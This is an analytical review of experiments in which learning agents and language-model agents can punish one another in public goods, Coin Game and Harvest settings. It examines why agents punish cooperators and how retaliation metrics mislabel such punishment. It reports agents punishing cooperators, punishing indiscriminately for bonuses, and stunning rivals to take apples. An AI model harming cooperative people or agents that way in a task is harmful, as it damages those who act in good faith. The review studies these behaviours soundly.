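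That is roughly the level of defection in the populations with direct punishment, yet the researchers found almost no unjust punishment there at the end. They don't say whether they counted random moves, but this result suggests they didn't. Both kinds of population had the same exploration rate, so exploration alone can't explain why unjust punishment persisted in only one kind.

Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast that third-party punishers didn't see enough defectors to learn whom to punish. That could explain why agents were slow to learn that punishing defectors is worthwhile. It is a less convincing explanation of why they punished cooperators, because they met cooperators all the time and lost 10 points whenever they punished one.

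Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least reward, so judging them by cooperation alone would be misleading. Each agent used one network for both kinds, and unjust punishment persisted. Agents also had twice as many chances to punish, so their mistakes reduced their reward more in total.

More information didn't help agents punish more accurately. When Dasgupta and Musolesi let the punishing network see reputations as well as moves, defection took over under both kinds of punishment. A player's reputation doesn't always match its current move, so reputation can distract the network from that move, which alone determines the bonus. Dasgupta and Musolesi found broadly the same behaviour in populations of up to 30 agents.

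### Learning to leave unmarked agents alone

If agents punish cooperators because they can't tell them apart from defectors, a clear signal should help. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) gave agents such a signal in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents at a time move around a grid and eat berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, the berries that agent eats are worth only 1 point each. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which kind of berry poisoned them.

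In some populations, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats one is marked, which means it appears to the others in a different colour. Any agent can fire a beam at another. The shooter then loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Firing at everyone gains points on average only if more than 20/35 of the targets, or about 57 percent, are marked.

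The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. They learned this fastest in populations with no taboo, where an agent always lost points for hitting another. They took longer to learn to hit marked agents, because an agent has to chase its target and aim. Agents learned to avoid the taboo berry only after the others had become good at hitting marked agents.

The researchers then added a "silly rule", a taboo on eating a second, harmless berry. Agents trained with this rule punished more at first and later ate fewer poisonous berries, apparently because they had more practice at punishing. The extra rule raised the group's total reward, but only in the middle of training.

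Dasgupta and Musolesi cite the study by Köster and colleagues as evidence that silly rules make unjust punishment rarer. Köster and colleagues instead report that silly rules help agents learn faster to enforce and obey the useful rule, and that misdirected punishment fell fastest with no rules at all.

An unmarked agent in this experiment isn't necessarily a cooperator, either. Berries are plentiful, and an agent that eats the poisonous kind mainly harms itself, so agents have no shared good to contribute to. Breaking the silly rule harms nobody, but agents still learn to punish it because punishing a marked agent earns a reward. The experiment shows that agents quickly stop a kind of punishment that lowers their own reward when they can see whom to avoid punishing. But the designers decide who deserves punishment, and the agents will enforce a pointless rule as readily as a useful one.

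### Rewarding agents for punishing as others do

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn whom to punish from a public record of every chance to punish and whether the agent who had that chance took it. Each agent has a classifier, a second network that learns from this record to predict whether the group would punish a given agent in a given situation. An agent gets a bonus for punishing if its classifier puts that probability at 50 percent or more, and a penalty for punishing if the probability is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty is twice the size of the bonus.

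In one of the two games, agents grow berries in three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and usually turns grey after eating for a while without planting, so the others can see who is free riding.

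Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more often and earned more than groups of ordinary agents. They punished about as much as ordinary agents in this game and more in the other, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the risk of being punished rose for grey agents and for those planting a colour other than the group's main one, relative to agents planting the main colour.

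An agent that plants a different colour is still working, so it isn't a free rider in the usual sense. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. An agent in such a group risked punishment for planting red berries, even though half the agents liked red best and switching to it would have been an improvement. Boyd and Richerson predicted this result for punishment in general, and here it occurred among agents that learn.

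Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. In a further experiment with the other game, they kept training it. The group's rewards rose sharply at first but soon fell again. The researchers suggest two possible reasons but could not decide between them. The classifier may have lost the ability to recognize free riding once it became rare, or it may have learned from random punishments that the group punishes cooperators.

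The training method described in their appendix makes the second explanation plausible. The classifier learns from a sample of punishments and a sample of missed chances to punish, and gives the two samples equal weight overall. Its estimate for a type of agent is therefore

(share of that type among those punished) / (share among those punished + share among those spared)

Suppose half the agents free ride, and the group punishes 6 percent of free riders and 2 percent of cooperators. Cooperators make up 25 percent of those punished and about 51 percent of those spared, so the estimate for cooperators is about 0.33. Punishing a cooperator then correctly brings a penalty.

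If free riding disappears but agents still punish 2 percent of cooperators at random, everyone punished and everyone spared is a cooperator. The estimate for cooperators then rises to 0.5, the threshold at which punishing them earns a bonus, even though the group spares them 98 percent of the time. If agents respond to the bonus, they punish more cooperators, and those punishments are added to the record. Cooperation can then break down because everyone was cooperating, even though no agent has a reason to object to cooperators.

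### When agents punish everything

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins of two colours on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Agents rewarded for punishing in line with the group ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

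In a group of two, an agent has only one partner whose punishment it has to match to earn the bonus. If both always punish, each can predict the other's punishment perfectly and collect the bonus. The punishment then doesn't deter anything, because each agent is punished whatever it does.

These agents punished cooperators, but not for cooperating. It is also unclear how far the result applies to Vinitsky's agents, because Tang and colleagues use the name of Vinitsky's method but cite a different paper for it, and they tested it against a method of their own.

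### A detector that looks for harm to its owner

In Tang's own method, agents don't learn by trial and error whether to punish. Each agent trains a detector to find the partner actions that would reduce the agent's own reward the most, and a formula then sets the punishment. The detector assigns a probability to every action open to the partner. If β is a setting that controls how evenly it spreads the probabilities, the best solution to its training problem makes

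probability of an action ∝ exp(−own reward after that action / β)

An action counts as defection if its probability is above average. With two possible actions, that means above 50 percent.

In a public goods game with five players, each can contribute 1 token, and the pot triples. Every contributed token pays each player 0.6, so an agent earns 0.6 less when a partner keeps the token. If β is also 0.6, the detector assigns about 73 percent to keeping and 27 percent to contributing, so it flags only keeping. A free rider using this detector would punish other free riders and leave contributors alone.

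The method works here because what is bad for the punisher is also bad for the group, but that isn't always true. In the wasteful game that Abbink and colleagues studied, giving nothing was best for the group. The detector would still flag a player who gave nothing, because the detector's owner would have earned 0.2 units from each unit that player contributed.

The detector also compares a partner's action only with the partner's other options, and in a game like this the punisher's own contribution doesn't affect the result. If a partner can give 15 or 20 tokens and gives 15, the detector flags that choice even if the punisher gave nothing. Punishing that partner would be antisocial by Herrmann's definition. When Tang and colleagues added two kinds of partial contribution to their public goods game, the formula set the punishment for them at 79 and 70 percent of the punishment for giving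 nothing. Full contributors received no punishment.

Tang and colleagues trained the detector only on rewards from the game, leaving out losses to punishment. If the detector counted those losses and treated punishing as one of the partner's actions, a free rider's detector would learn to flag the cooperators who punish the free rider. The method would then produce revenge, and the agent could not distinguish it from the punishment of defection.

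To see how much the detector mattered, they replaced it with an untrained network that flagged actions arbitrarily. The group's reward in the Coin Game, not counting punishment, fell from 24.6 to 0.01. This doesn't prove that arbitrary punishment caused the drop. If two agents take every coin they can reach, the partner loses 2 points on about half the coins, and the total also comes to about zero.

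A second game gives better evidence. Four agents can each hunt a hare for 1 point, or at least two of them can hunt a stag together for 10 points. Selfish agents hunt hares. With the untrained detector, the group's reward fell from 19.0 to 0.01, so the agents hardly caught anything. Each punisher could take up to 0.4 points from an agent, so three could take 1.2, more than a hare is worth. Arbitrary punishment can apparently stop agents from doing anything useful, including things that selfish agents would do by themselves.

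### Removing rivals

In some games, agents harm one another even though they get no bonus for punishing. The best-known is Harvest, where agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once all its apples are picked, so cooperating means leaving some unpicked. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for a while.

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) summarises what Pérolat and colleagues found in this game. Agents first explore, then learn to pick apples so efficiently that they destroy the supply. Eventually they learn to remove competitors with the beam, and the few that remain can live off the apples that grow back. The apples survive because fewer agents are picking them, though none of the agents has learned restraint.

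*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports measured payoffs for a two-agent version. Cooperators never stun their partner and sometimes wait for apples to grow back. Defectors stun their partner and pick everything. The table gives an agent's own average reward per step.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Defect | 0.9 | 0.06 |

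Defecting gains an agent 0.6 per step against a cooperator but only 0.07 against another defector, partly because cooperators don't shoot back. Cooperators are therefore much better targets, unlike in the standard public goods game, where a free rider depends on the people who contribute.

The pair also earns more in total when one agent keeps the other out of the game (0.89 per step) than when both cooperate (0.6). Removing a competitor can therefore raise total income while leaving one agent with almost nothing. But these payoffs combine stunning with greedy picking, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from stunning alone.

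Not all agents learn to attack in Harvest. In the version used in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the beam is weaker because it moves its target to a random place, where the target can go on picking apples. Use of the beam fell towards zero under every algorithm tested except HAPPO and its variant 0.5-FHAPPO. Agents trained with different algorithms learned different amounts of aggression in the same game, so the payoffs alone don't determine the outcome.

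In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) used a much harsher beam, which took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. They linked the agents in a network and rewarded them partly for the success of particular neighbours. In some runs, agents at the edge of the network fired indiscriminately to compete for apples. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired, which can't show whether careful pickers were hit more than greedy ones.

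The main problem with using Harvest as evidence of antisocial punishment is that an agent that fires at whoever is closest to an apple will hit cooperators, but would also hit anyone else in the same place. To show that cooperation itself attracts attacks, researchers would need to compare how often agents fire at careful and greedy pickers who are equally close and well placed.

Wu's own experiment does take account of the target's behaviour. Agents form opinions of those they see, share those opinions with others nearby and receive rewards that depend on their own reputation. Tagging an agent in good standing counts as antisocial and damages the tagger's reputation. Spreading reputations made behaviour in Harvest more peaceful. But the reputation reward gives agents a reason to spare those in good standing, so the result doesn't show what they would learn without it.

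Wu also mentions research in which agents' rewards in Harvest include a penalty for unequal payoffs. Such an agent may try to bring down anyone who is ahead of it. This would punish a greedy picker if the leader got ahead by stripping the trees, but it would harm a cooperator if the leader picked carefully and was lucky with regrowth. Shot counts alone can't distinguish these cases either.

### Which causes the experiments have shown

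Exploration causes some punishment of cooperators. In Köster's experiment, misdirected punishment fell soon after the agents' actions became less random. Exploration may have longer-lasting indirect effects if other agents learn from the random punishments, as may have happened with Vinitsky's classifier.

Poor discrimination is the most likely explanation for the unjust punishment that persisted among the third-party punishers, but Dasgupta and Musolesi didn't test it directly. It would be easy to test with exploration switched off, because the punishing network observes only two moves, each with two possible values, so there are four combinations to check.

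The design of the reward is the best-supported explanation for why agents punish cooperators. Raising the bonus for punishing defectors from 7 to 12 was enough to make populations that had never punished start punishing, and in some of them cooperators continued to suffer. Agents in the Coin Game punished everything when they earned a bonus for matching each other's punishment. The rewards can explain both results without any hostility toward cooperators.

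Rivalry also leads agents to attack one another, even without a bonus for punishing, but it hasn't been shown that they single out cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation gave agents no reason to do so, although agents in some populations competed to be chosen as partners, as people did in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment. Punishing a rival didn't lower the rival's reputation, and it lowered the punisher's own if the rival had cooperated.

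None of these experiments demonstrates learned revenge, and some of them rule it out. Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishing network gets no information about who punished the agent earlier. Neither does the partner's, so striking back can't deter the partner within an episode. Even if it could, the agent would lose 10 points by striking back and save only 3 for each punishment avoided. A reward one round away counts for 90 percent of an immediate one, so a strike would have to prevent the partner's next five punishments to bring a net gain. In the standard game, where the punisher loses 1 point for every 3 the target loses, preventing just the next one would be enough.

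The agents in Köster's and Vinitsky's experiments have some memory and can see others fire, so they might be able to learn revenge. The researchers didn't test whether an agent that had just been hit was more likely to fire at the agent that hit it, or at anyone else.

Many people keep paying to punish cooperators even when it brings them no income, and none of these studies reproduces that pattern without a built-in reward for punishing. Most of these agents either stopped punishing when it was unprofitable or punished for a bonus, and those in Harvest attacked to get apples. The closest match is the third-party punishers who kept punishing cooperators at a loss of 10 points, but only in populations where punishing defectors was profitable. None of the studies reports a targeting slope like the one Andrews estimated for people, although *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural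 Games* (2026) reports one for language models.

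## What language-model agents do when they can punish

Language models can also play these games, but their punishment has a different origin. Reinforcement-learning agents repeat a move because rewards have followed it. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and its developers then fine-tune it, usually to follow instructions. An experimenter describes the game in a prompt and reads the model's decision from its reply. In most of the experiments below, the model sees its payoffs only as text and learns nothing from them, so it can keep punishing cooperators indefinitely even if it loses tokens by doing so.

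Language models learn from text that describes how people play games like these, and this can influence their choices more than the payoffs do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds every time but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, where defecting earns more points. The model lost points by defecting in the changed game, so it was probably reproducing that human pattern.

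In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, Teo compared models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions contributed more in the first round, and no other setting affected first-round contributions as much.

### Qwen 2.5 in the standard game

Teo's study is the most direct test of whom these agents punish. It used openly available Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four copies of the same model played ten rounds under the rules of the 2008 experiment.

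| Model size, in billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
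| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Over all ten rounds, high contributors received more punishment than low contributors in three of the six models. The largest model punished low contributors more, and the other two punished both groups about equally. Teo compares the pattern in the first three models with the antisocial punishment Herrmann found, but the models' pattern is more extreme, since Andrews found no city where people who gave more received more punishment.

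Punishment also varied steeply with contributions. If Teo counts punishment in points, a player in the 1.5B groups who gave 20 tokens received about 6 more points than one who gave 10. Each extra token contributed then brought 1.86 tokens in additional fines, on top of the 0.6 tokens it cost to contribute. In the 32B groups, an extra token saved 0.75 tokens in fines, more than the 0.6 it cost, so punishment made contributing worthwhile. The agents still gave slightly less with punishment than without it.

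Contributions fell at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens in the final round. Teo contrasts this with a rise of about 12 tokens among people, but that figure comes from experiments in which punishment worked very well. Teo's other human data come from St. Gallen, where punishment also helped. The agents' response differs greatly from that of people in Zurich or Boston, but much less from that of people in Athens, where punishment didn't raise contributions.

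### Reflex or revenge

Teo concludes that the agents punish high contributors by reflex, not out of revenge. One reason is that the punishment an agent received in one round was barely correlated with the punishment it dealt out in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12.

Teo's prompts make this result hard to interpret. The appendix reproduces them, and none tells an agent that another player has punished it. When deciding whom to punish, the agent sees its own contribution, the other three contributions and the price of a point. The prompt for the next contribution does list past earnings, so an agent might work out that it had lost tokens, but the punishment prompt leaves even those out. An agent that doesn't know about a punishment can't avenge it. The correlations would probably have been close to zero even for a model inclined to retaliate. (Correlations across rounds are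 weak evidence about retaliation in any case.)

The same omission may explain why punishment didn't raise contributions, since a free rider who doesn't know that giving nothing caused the loss has little reason to change. Teo also found that these models hardly adjust to events in the game. Without punishment, contributions among people in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

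Teo's other reason is that the pattern was already present in round 1. This is better evidence, because nobody had been punished yet, so no agent had anything to avenge. The 1.5B and 14B agents punished high contributors in that round, with slopes of 1.41 and 1.04, which were higher than their slopes over the whole game.

The 7B model doesn't fit this account. It started by punishing low contributors more, with a slope of −0.54 in round 1, and the slope became positive only when Teo included the later rounds. A reflex present from the start can't explain that change. The model may have come to treat contributors differently as the game went on, or the positive slope may result from combining rounds. Suppose everyone gives 10 tokens and receives 2 punishment points in an early round, and everyone gives 16 and receives 5 in a late one. The slope across the two rounds is 0.5, although nobody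 has singled out a high contributor. Comparing players within the same group and round would settle this, but Teo doesn't report one.

Chance could also explain some of the differences between models. Each setting had 24 groups, with 96 players in round 1. Copies of one model tend to choose similar contributions, so a few unusual players can determine the slope. Teo gives no standard errors for the slopes and describes the whole pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication.

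Even the clear cases at 1.5B and 14B may not involve a reaction to generosity. The prompt in Teo's example lists contributions of 14, 8 and 11, then asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each player without repeating what the pot is for. A small model might produce a positive slope simply by writing larger numbers next to larger contributions. Teo didn't test this. One test would be to replace the deduction with a bonus, because a model that copies would then give the most generous players the largest bonuses.

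### Wording and unreadable answers

Teo repeated the game with four names for the same sanction: deduction, fee, points and punishment. The slopes moved substantially from one name to another, although Teo doesn't publish them separately. The draft does report final contributions under each name:

| Name of the sanction | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 11.08 | 12.57 | 10.70 | 7.98 |
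| Deduction | 10.79 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Fee | 9.78 | 16.03 | 7.73 | 5.49 |
| Points | 9.34 | 13.07 | 5.92 | 5.87 |

No name for the sanction consistently produced the lowest contributions, so Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the sanction's cost rather than its name. The table only weakly supports this. At 14B, changing the name moved contributions by up to 4.8 tokens, while adding punishment in the "deduction" version lowered them by only 2.2. At 7B, contributions were slightly higher when the sanction was called a "fee" than in the game without punishment.

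Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, found the same kind of sensitivity in a public goods game. They added a sentence to each agent's profile that gave it a dislike of inequality. Different wordings of that sentence could move the outcome in opposite directions, and its position in the profile also affected it.

Another problem is that when Teo's program can't find any numbers in an agent's reply, it records that the agent assigned no punishment. Teo accepts that this understates total punishment but argues that it hardly affects the slopes and correlations. Random failures would shrink a slope without changing its sign. If 40 percent of answers were lost at random, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.6. Random failures would also hide part of any link between rounds. If a model's answers are harder for the program to read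 when the model punishes free riders, perhaps because it gives longer explanations, the failures could change the slope's sign. Teo doesn't report how often the failures occurred.

### More punishment, lower contributions

Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark, published in August 2026, covers more models. It tested 12 that can run on a single consumer graphics card, in several games including the public goods game with the usual group size, return and price of punishment. Final contributions with and without punishment could be compared for nine of the models. In four of these, contributions were significantly lower with punishment, by as much as 53 percent of the agents' 20 points, or nearly 11 points.

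Most of the models punished readily. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 percent of runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Contributions fell more in models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

Bin Tareaf takes this to mean that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. That interpretation is fair if most of the punishment fell on free riders, but if it fell on contributors, the agents that gave less afterwards were responding much as people do. The article reports how much each agent spent on punishment but not whom it punished, so readers can't tell which happened. Bin Tareaf has released the transcripts of 8,220 runs. Because agents choose how many points to spend on each target, other researchers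 could use the transcripts to calculate targeting slopes.

The correlation is also hard to interpret. Models that gave nearly everything without punishment could reduce their contributions by more than those that already gave nothing. Low contributions might also provoke punishment as well as result from it. The two models that never punished may have had no differences between players to react to. In the ordinary game, agents based on Qwen3-8B all gave everything, and those based on Qwen3-14B averaged exactly half in every run.

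Two of Teo's models also appear in SILICA, and comparing the results shows how much the set-up matters. Without punishment, the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 was contributing 15.6 tokens by the end of Teo's game and about 9.6 by the end of Bin Tareaf's. The 14B version was contributing 12.5 in Teo's and about 15.8 in Bin Tareaf's. The rules were almost the same, but these gaps are larger than any effect of punishment in Teo's main comparison. Bin Tareaf found that presenting an agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence raised the 7B model's contributions by 21 percent of its endowment.

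### Larger models and reasoning models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including some trained to reason at length before answering. Seven agents played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Those in the sanctioning group could spend a token to take 3 tokens from another member or to give that member 1.

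Every model rewarded more than it punished. The ratio of punishments to rewards ran from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. In the human experiment on which this one was based, the ratio was 1.66. Some reasoning models mostly gave little or nothing. Agents based on o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of cases, while the four ordinary models never did.

The agents had to name the target of each punishment, and the prompt showed them what everyone in their group had given. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report punishment by the target's contribution. Some of it can be worked out from their averages. A reward moves a token from one agent to another without changing the total, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens. Agents also receive 40 tokens a round before contributing, so

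average earnings = 40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens assigned per agent)

GPT-4o gave 13.71 tokens on average and earned 48.07, which implies almost no punishment, as the reported ratio suggests. GPT-4o-mini gave 14.88 and earned 41.40, which implies nearly two punishment tokens per agent per round. No GPT-4o-mini agent gave 5 tokens or fewer, and 83 percent of contributions were 15 or more. If only contributions below 15 had been punished, each would have led to a loss of about 34 tokens. It seems more likely that high contributors received a good part of the punishment.

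That would still not make the punishment antisocial by Herrmann's definition, because someone who gave 20 may have punished someone who gave 15. The averages don't show whether this happened, but they do show that a model can cooperate at a high level and still lose a lot to punishment when there are no free riders to punish.

Unlike Teo's agents, these agents knew how much punishment they had received. They couldn't single out a particular agent from one round to the next, because the experimenters reshuffled the identification numbers every round. One o1-mini agent gave 10 tokens in the first round and ended with a loss of about 11 after others punished it. It cited the loss as a reason to avoid the sanctioning group, and gave nothing in the other group rather than retaliating. This is only one agent, but the standard game doesn't let agents respond to punishment by changing groups.

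The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into 15 categories. Models that became more cooperative over time mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation in about 31 percent of their explanations for sanctions. Revenge had no category of its own, so the analysis doesn't show how often agents gave it as a reason.

### Do agents punish those who promise to cooperate?

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, report something closer to antisocial punishment. Mixed groups of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played the standard game with punishment. Letting each agent send the others one word before playing raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but cut average payoffs from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation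 and punishment.

Exploitation alone can't explain the fall in earnings, because a contribution raises the group's total no matter who benefits. Without punishment, agents that contributed 48 percent would have earned about 258 tokens each over ten rounds, and those that contributed 71 percent about 285. Punishment therefore reduced earnings by about 73 tokens per agent in silent groups and 158 in groups that could communicate.

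These estimates are rough. In a version where the pot quadrupled, Madmoun and Lahlou describe an average of 480 tokens as the best possible result, but full contribution over ten rounds should pay 800. Either the length of the game varied or the payoffs contain an error.

More importantly, they don't count who was punished. The one punishment they quote was of a low contributor. An agent based on DeepSeek-V3 punished a player who had given 10 tokens when others had given between 12 and 15. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked agents to decide whether punishment was a worthwhile way "to enforce cooperation". Teo's prompt suggested no purpose for punishment, so a model that punishes free riders under the first prompt might behave differently under Teo's.

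### Choosing whether to have punishment

Other experiments test whether agents want to punish at all. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents watched another player behave selfishly and could pay to punish that player. They did so in 64.8 percent of cases when others could see their choice and in 48.9 percent when nobody could. Reputation evidently affects how often these agents punish, even though no training reward depends on their reputation. Because the target had been selfish, the result doesn't show how often the agents would punish someone generous.

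Agents may also avoid punishing each other when they write the rules themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents deliberate about rules in three environments, one of them a public goods game. In 30 runs, they never proposed that one agent should pay to reduce another's payoff. They instead proposed penalties that an overseer or the simulation would administer. An evolutionary search over rules did produce punishment between agents.

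### Current frontier models

Teo's targeting slopes and Bin Tareaf's link between spending and falling contributions come entirely from small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Bin Tareaf states that SILICA does not establish how frontier models behave. Guzman Piedrahita's experiments include models that were near the frontier when the experiments ran, between January and March 2025, but have long since fallen behind it. Two of the reasoning settings were run only once each.

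A larger and more recent model doesn't fill the gap. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding whole teams of agents for their joint results. In their tests of collective action, cooperation didn't improve uniformly and varied with the agents' incentives and with enforcement. They describe the model as below the frontier, and it is also a poor guide to models that are only given a prompt, because it learned from rewards.

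None of these studies measures whether a current frontier model punishes high contributors more than low ones. Results from small models are an unreliable guide to frontier models, because even cooperation without punishment varies widely from model to model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of Anthropic's larger models were within 2.5 percentage points of one another, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated at most 6.3 percent of the time. A model's developer and training may therefore matter as much as its size, so Teo's results, which come from six models in one family, may not apply to other families.

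## How punishment of cooperators gets counted as retaliation

The record of a game shows who harmed whom and when, but not why. To estimate how much of an agent's aggression is retaliation, a researcher may therefore check whether someone harmed the agent earlier. The simplest rule counts a harmful act as retaliation if anyone harmed the agent in the previous k steps, and as a first strike otherwise. This kind of measure is called a provocation-conditioned metric.

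Researchers usually summarise the results as a difference between two rates:

retaliation score = (harm rate when someone harmed the actor in the last k steps) − (harm rate otherwise)

An agent that harms others in 40 percent of steps after an attack and in 10 percent of other steps scores 30 percentage points. A high score is supposed to mean that the agent mostly retaliates, and a score near zero that it attacks regardless of provocation. The calculation uses only a list of harmful acts, not contributions or motives.

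### Published versions

Most published measures of retaliation come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting harms the partner, and they count only responses made within one round. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three language models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) play 100-round games and scored how "retaliatory" and "troublemaking" each one was. The retaliatory score is the share of the partner's unprovoked defections that the model answered by defecting in the next round. The troublemaking score is the share of the partner's cooperative moves that the model followed by defecting.

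In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used a similar definition in a tournament between language models and 240 classical strategies. They counted any defection as retaliation if the opponent had defected in the previous round.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tests 11 models on 24 games, uses both a single rate and a difference. Its retaliation rate is the probability of defecting after the opponent defects. Its reciprocity score is the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates, minus the probability of cooperating after the opponent defects. When there are only two moves, the reciprocity score equals the retaliation score above.

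The difference between how often a player defects after defection and how often it defects after cooperation is more informative than the retaliation rate alone. A baseline program in M3-BENCH that always defects has a retaliation rate of 100 percent, because it defects after every defection, but a reciprocity score of zero, because it defects just as often after cooperation. The same caution applies to *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that Google's Gemini retaliated against 84.9 percent of defections when it had not reasoned about the opponent and 96.6 percent when it had. If Gemini also defected after 80 percent of cooperative moves, the 84.9 percent would mostly reflect a habit of defecting.

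Even the difference can mislead, especially in games where punishing is separate from contributing.

### When the record leaves out free riding

In the opening section's example, A, B and C contribute 20 tokens each, D contributes nothing, and A spends 3 tokens to take 9 from D. Suppose everyone contributes the same amounts in the second round, and D now spends 3 tokens to take 9 from A. With a window of one round, the metric gives these labels:

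| Round | Event | Provocation-conditioned metric | Compared with the punisher's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D keeps 20 tokens, which costs A, B and C 8 each | Not recorded | Free riding |
| 1 | A takes 9 tokens from D | First strike | Prosocial punishment |
| 2 | D keeps 20 tokens again | Not recorded | Free riding |
| 2 | D takes 9 tokens from A | Retaliation | Antisocial punishment |

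The record of harm contains only deductions, so A appears to have started the conflict. But D had already reduced the other three players' combined earnings by 24 tokens by keeping the tokens instead of contributing them, while D lost only 9 tokens from A's punishment.

The result becomes more lopsided over ten rounds if A punishes D in every round and D punishes A in every round from the second. All nine of D's punishments count as retaliation. A's first two count as first strikes, because D did not punish A until round two, and the other eight count as retaliation. D's retaliation score is 100 points and A's is zero. D looks like a player who punishes only in retaliation, and A looks like one who punishes whether or not it was punished first, although A punishes only the free rider.

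D may be retaliating in that example. But suppose D doesn't care about A's punishments and takes 9 tokens from A in all ten rounds only because A contributes. Nine of D's ten punishments would still count as retaliation, because A had punished D in the round before. D's retaliation score would correctly be zero, but half of the comparison would rest on D's decision in round one alone.

The prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because free riding and harming the partner are the same move, so defecting on a cooperator is recorded as harming them. But the game doesn't show why an agent defects after its partner has defected. The agent may be punishing the partner, or it may just have stopped expecting cooperation and be protecting itself.

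### When the most punished agents also punish the most

Differences between agents can produce a high retaliation score even if nobody reacts to anything. Suppose half of a population are free riders and half are cooperators. In each round, a free rider has a 60 percent chance of receiving punishment and a 30 percent chance of punishing someone in the next round, whether or not anyone punished it. For cooperators, the chances are 10 percent and 5 percent. Over 1,000 rounds of each type, the expected numbers are as follows:

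| | Rounds after receiving punishment | Acts of punishment in them | Other rounds | Acts of punishment in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 600 | 180 | 400 | 120 |
| Cooperators | 100 | 5 | 900 | 45 |
| Both | 700 | 185 | 1,300 | 165 |

Agents punish in 26 percent of the rounds that follow punishment (185 out of 700) and in 13 percent of the others (165 out of 1,300). The score is the difference between these rates, about 14 points, although it would be zero for either type of agent alone. It is positive because free riders punish more often and account for 86 percent of the cases in which an agent had just been punished, but only 31 percent of the rest.

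More than half of the punishments (185 out of 350) are labelled retaliation, and free riders carried out 180 of those. If those free riders punished only cooperators, nearly all the punishments labelled retaliation would be antisocial punishment that had nothing to do with revenge.

Punishing free riders more often would make them look less aggressive, even if they went on punishing others exactly as before. If their chance of being punished rose from 60 to 90 percent, their first strikes would fall from 120 to 30, and the other 270 punishments they gave would count as retaliation. A researcher who counted only first strikes might wrongly conclude that the added punishment had made them less aggressive.

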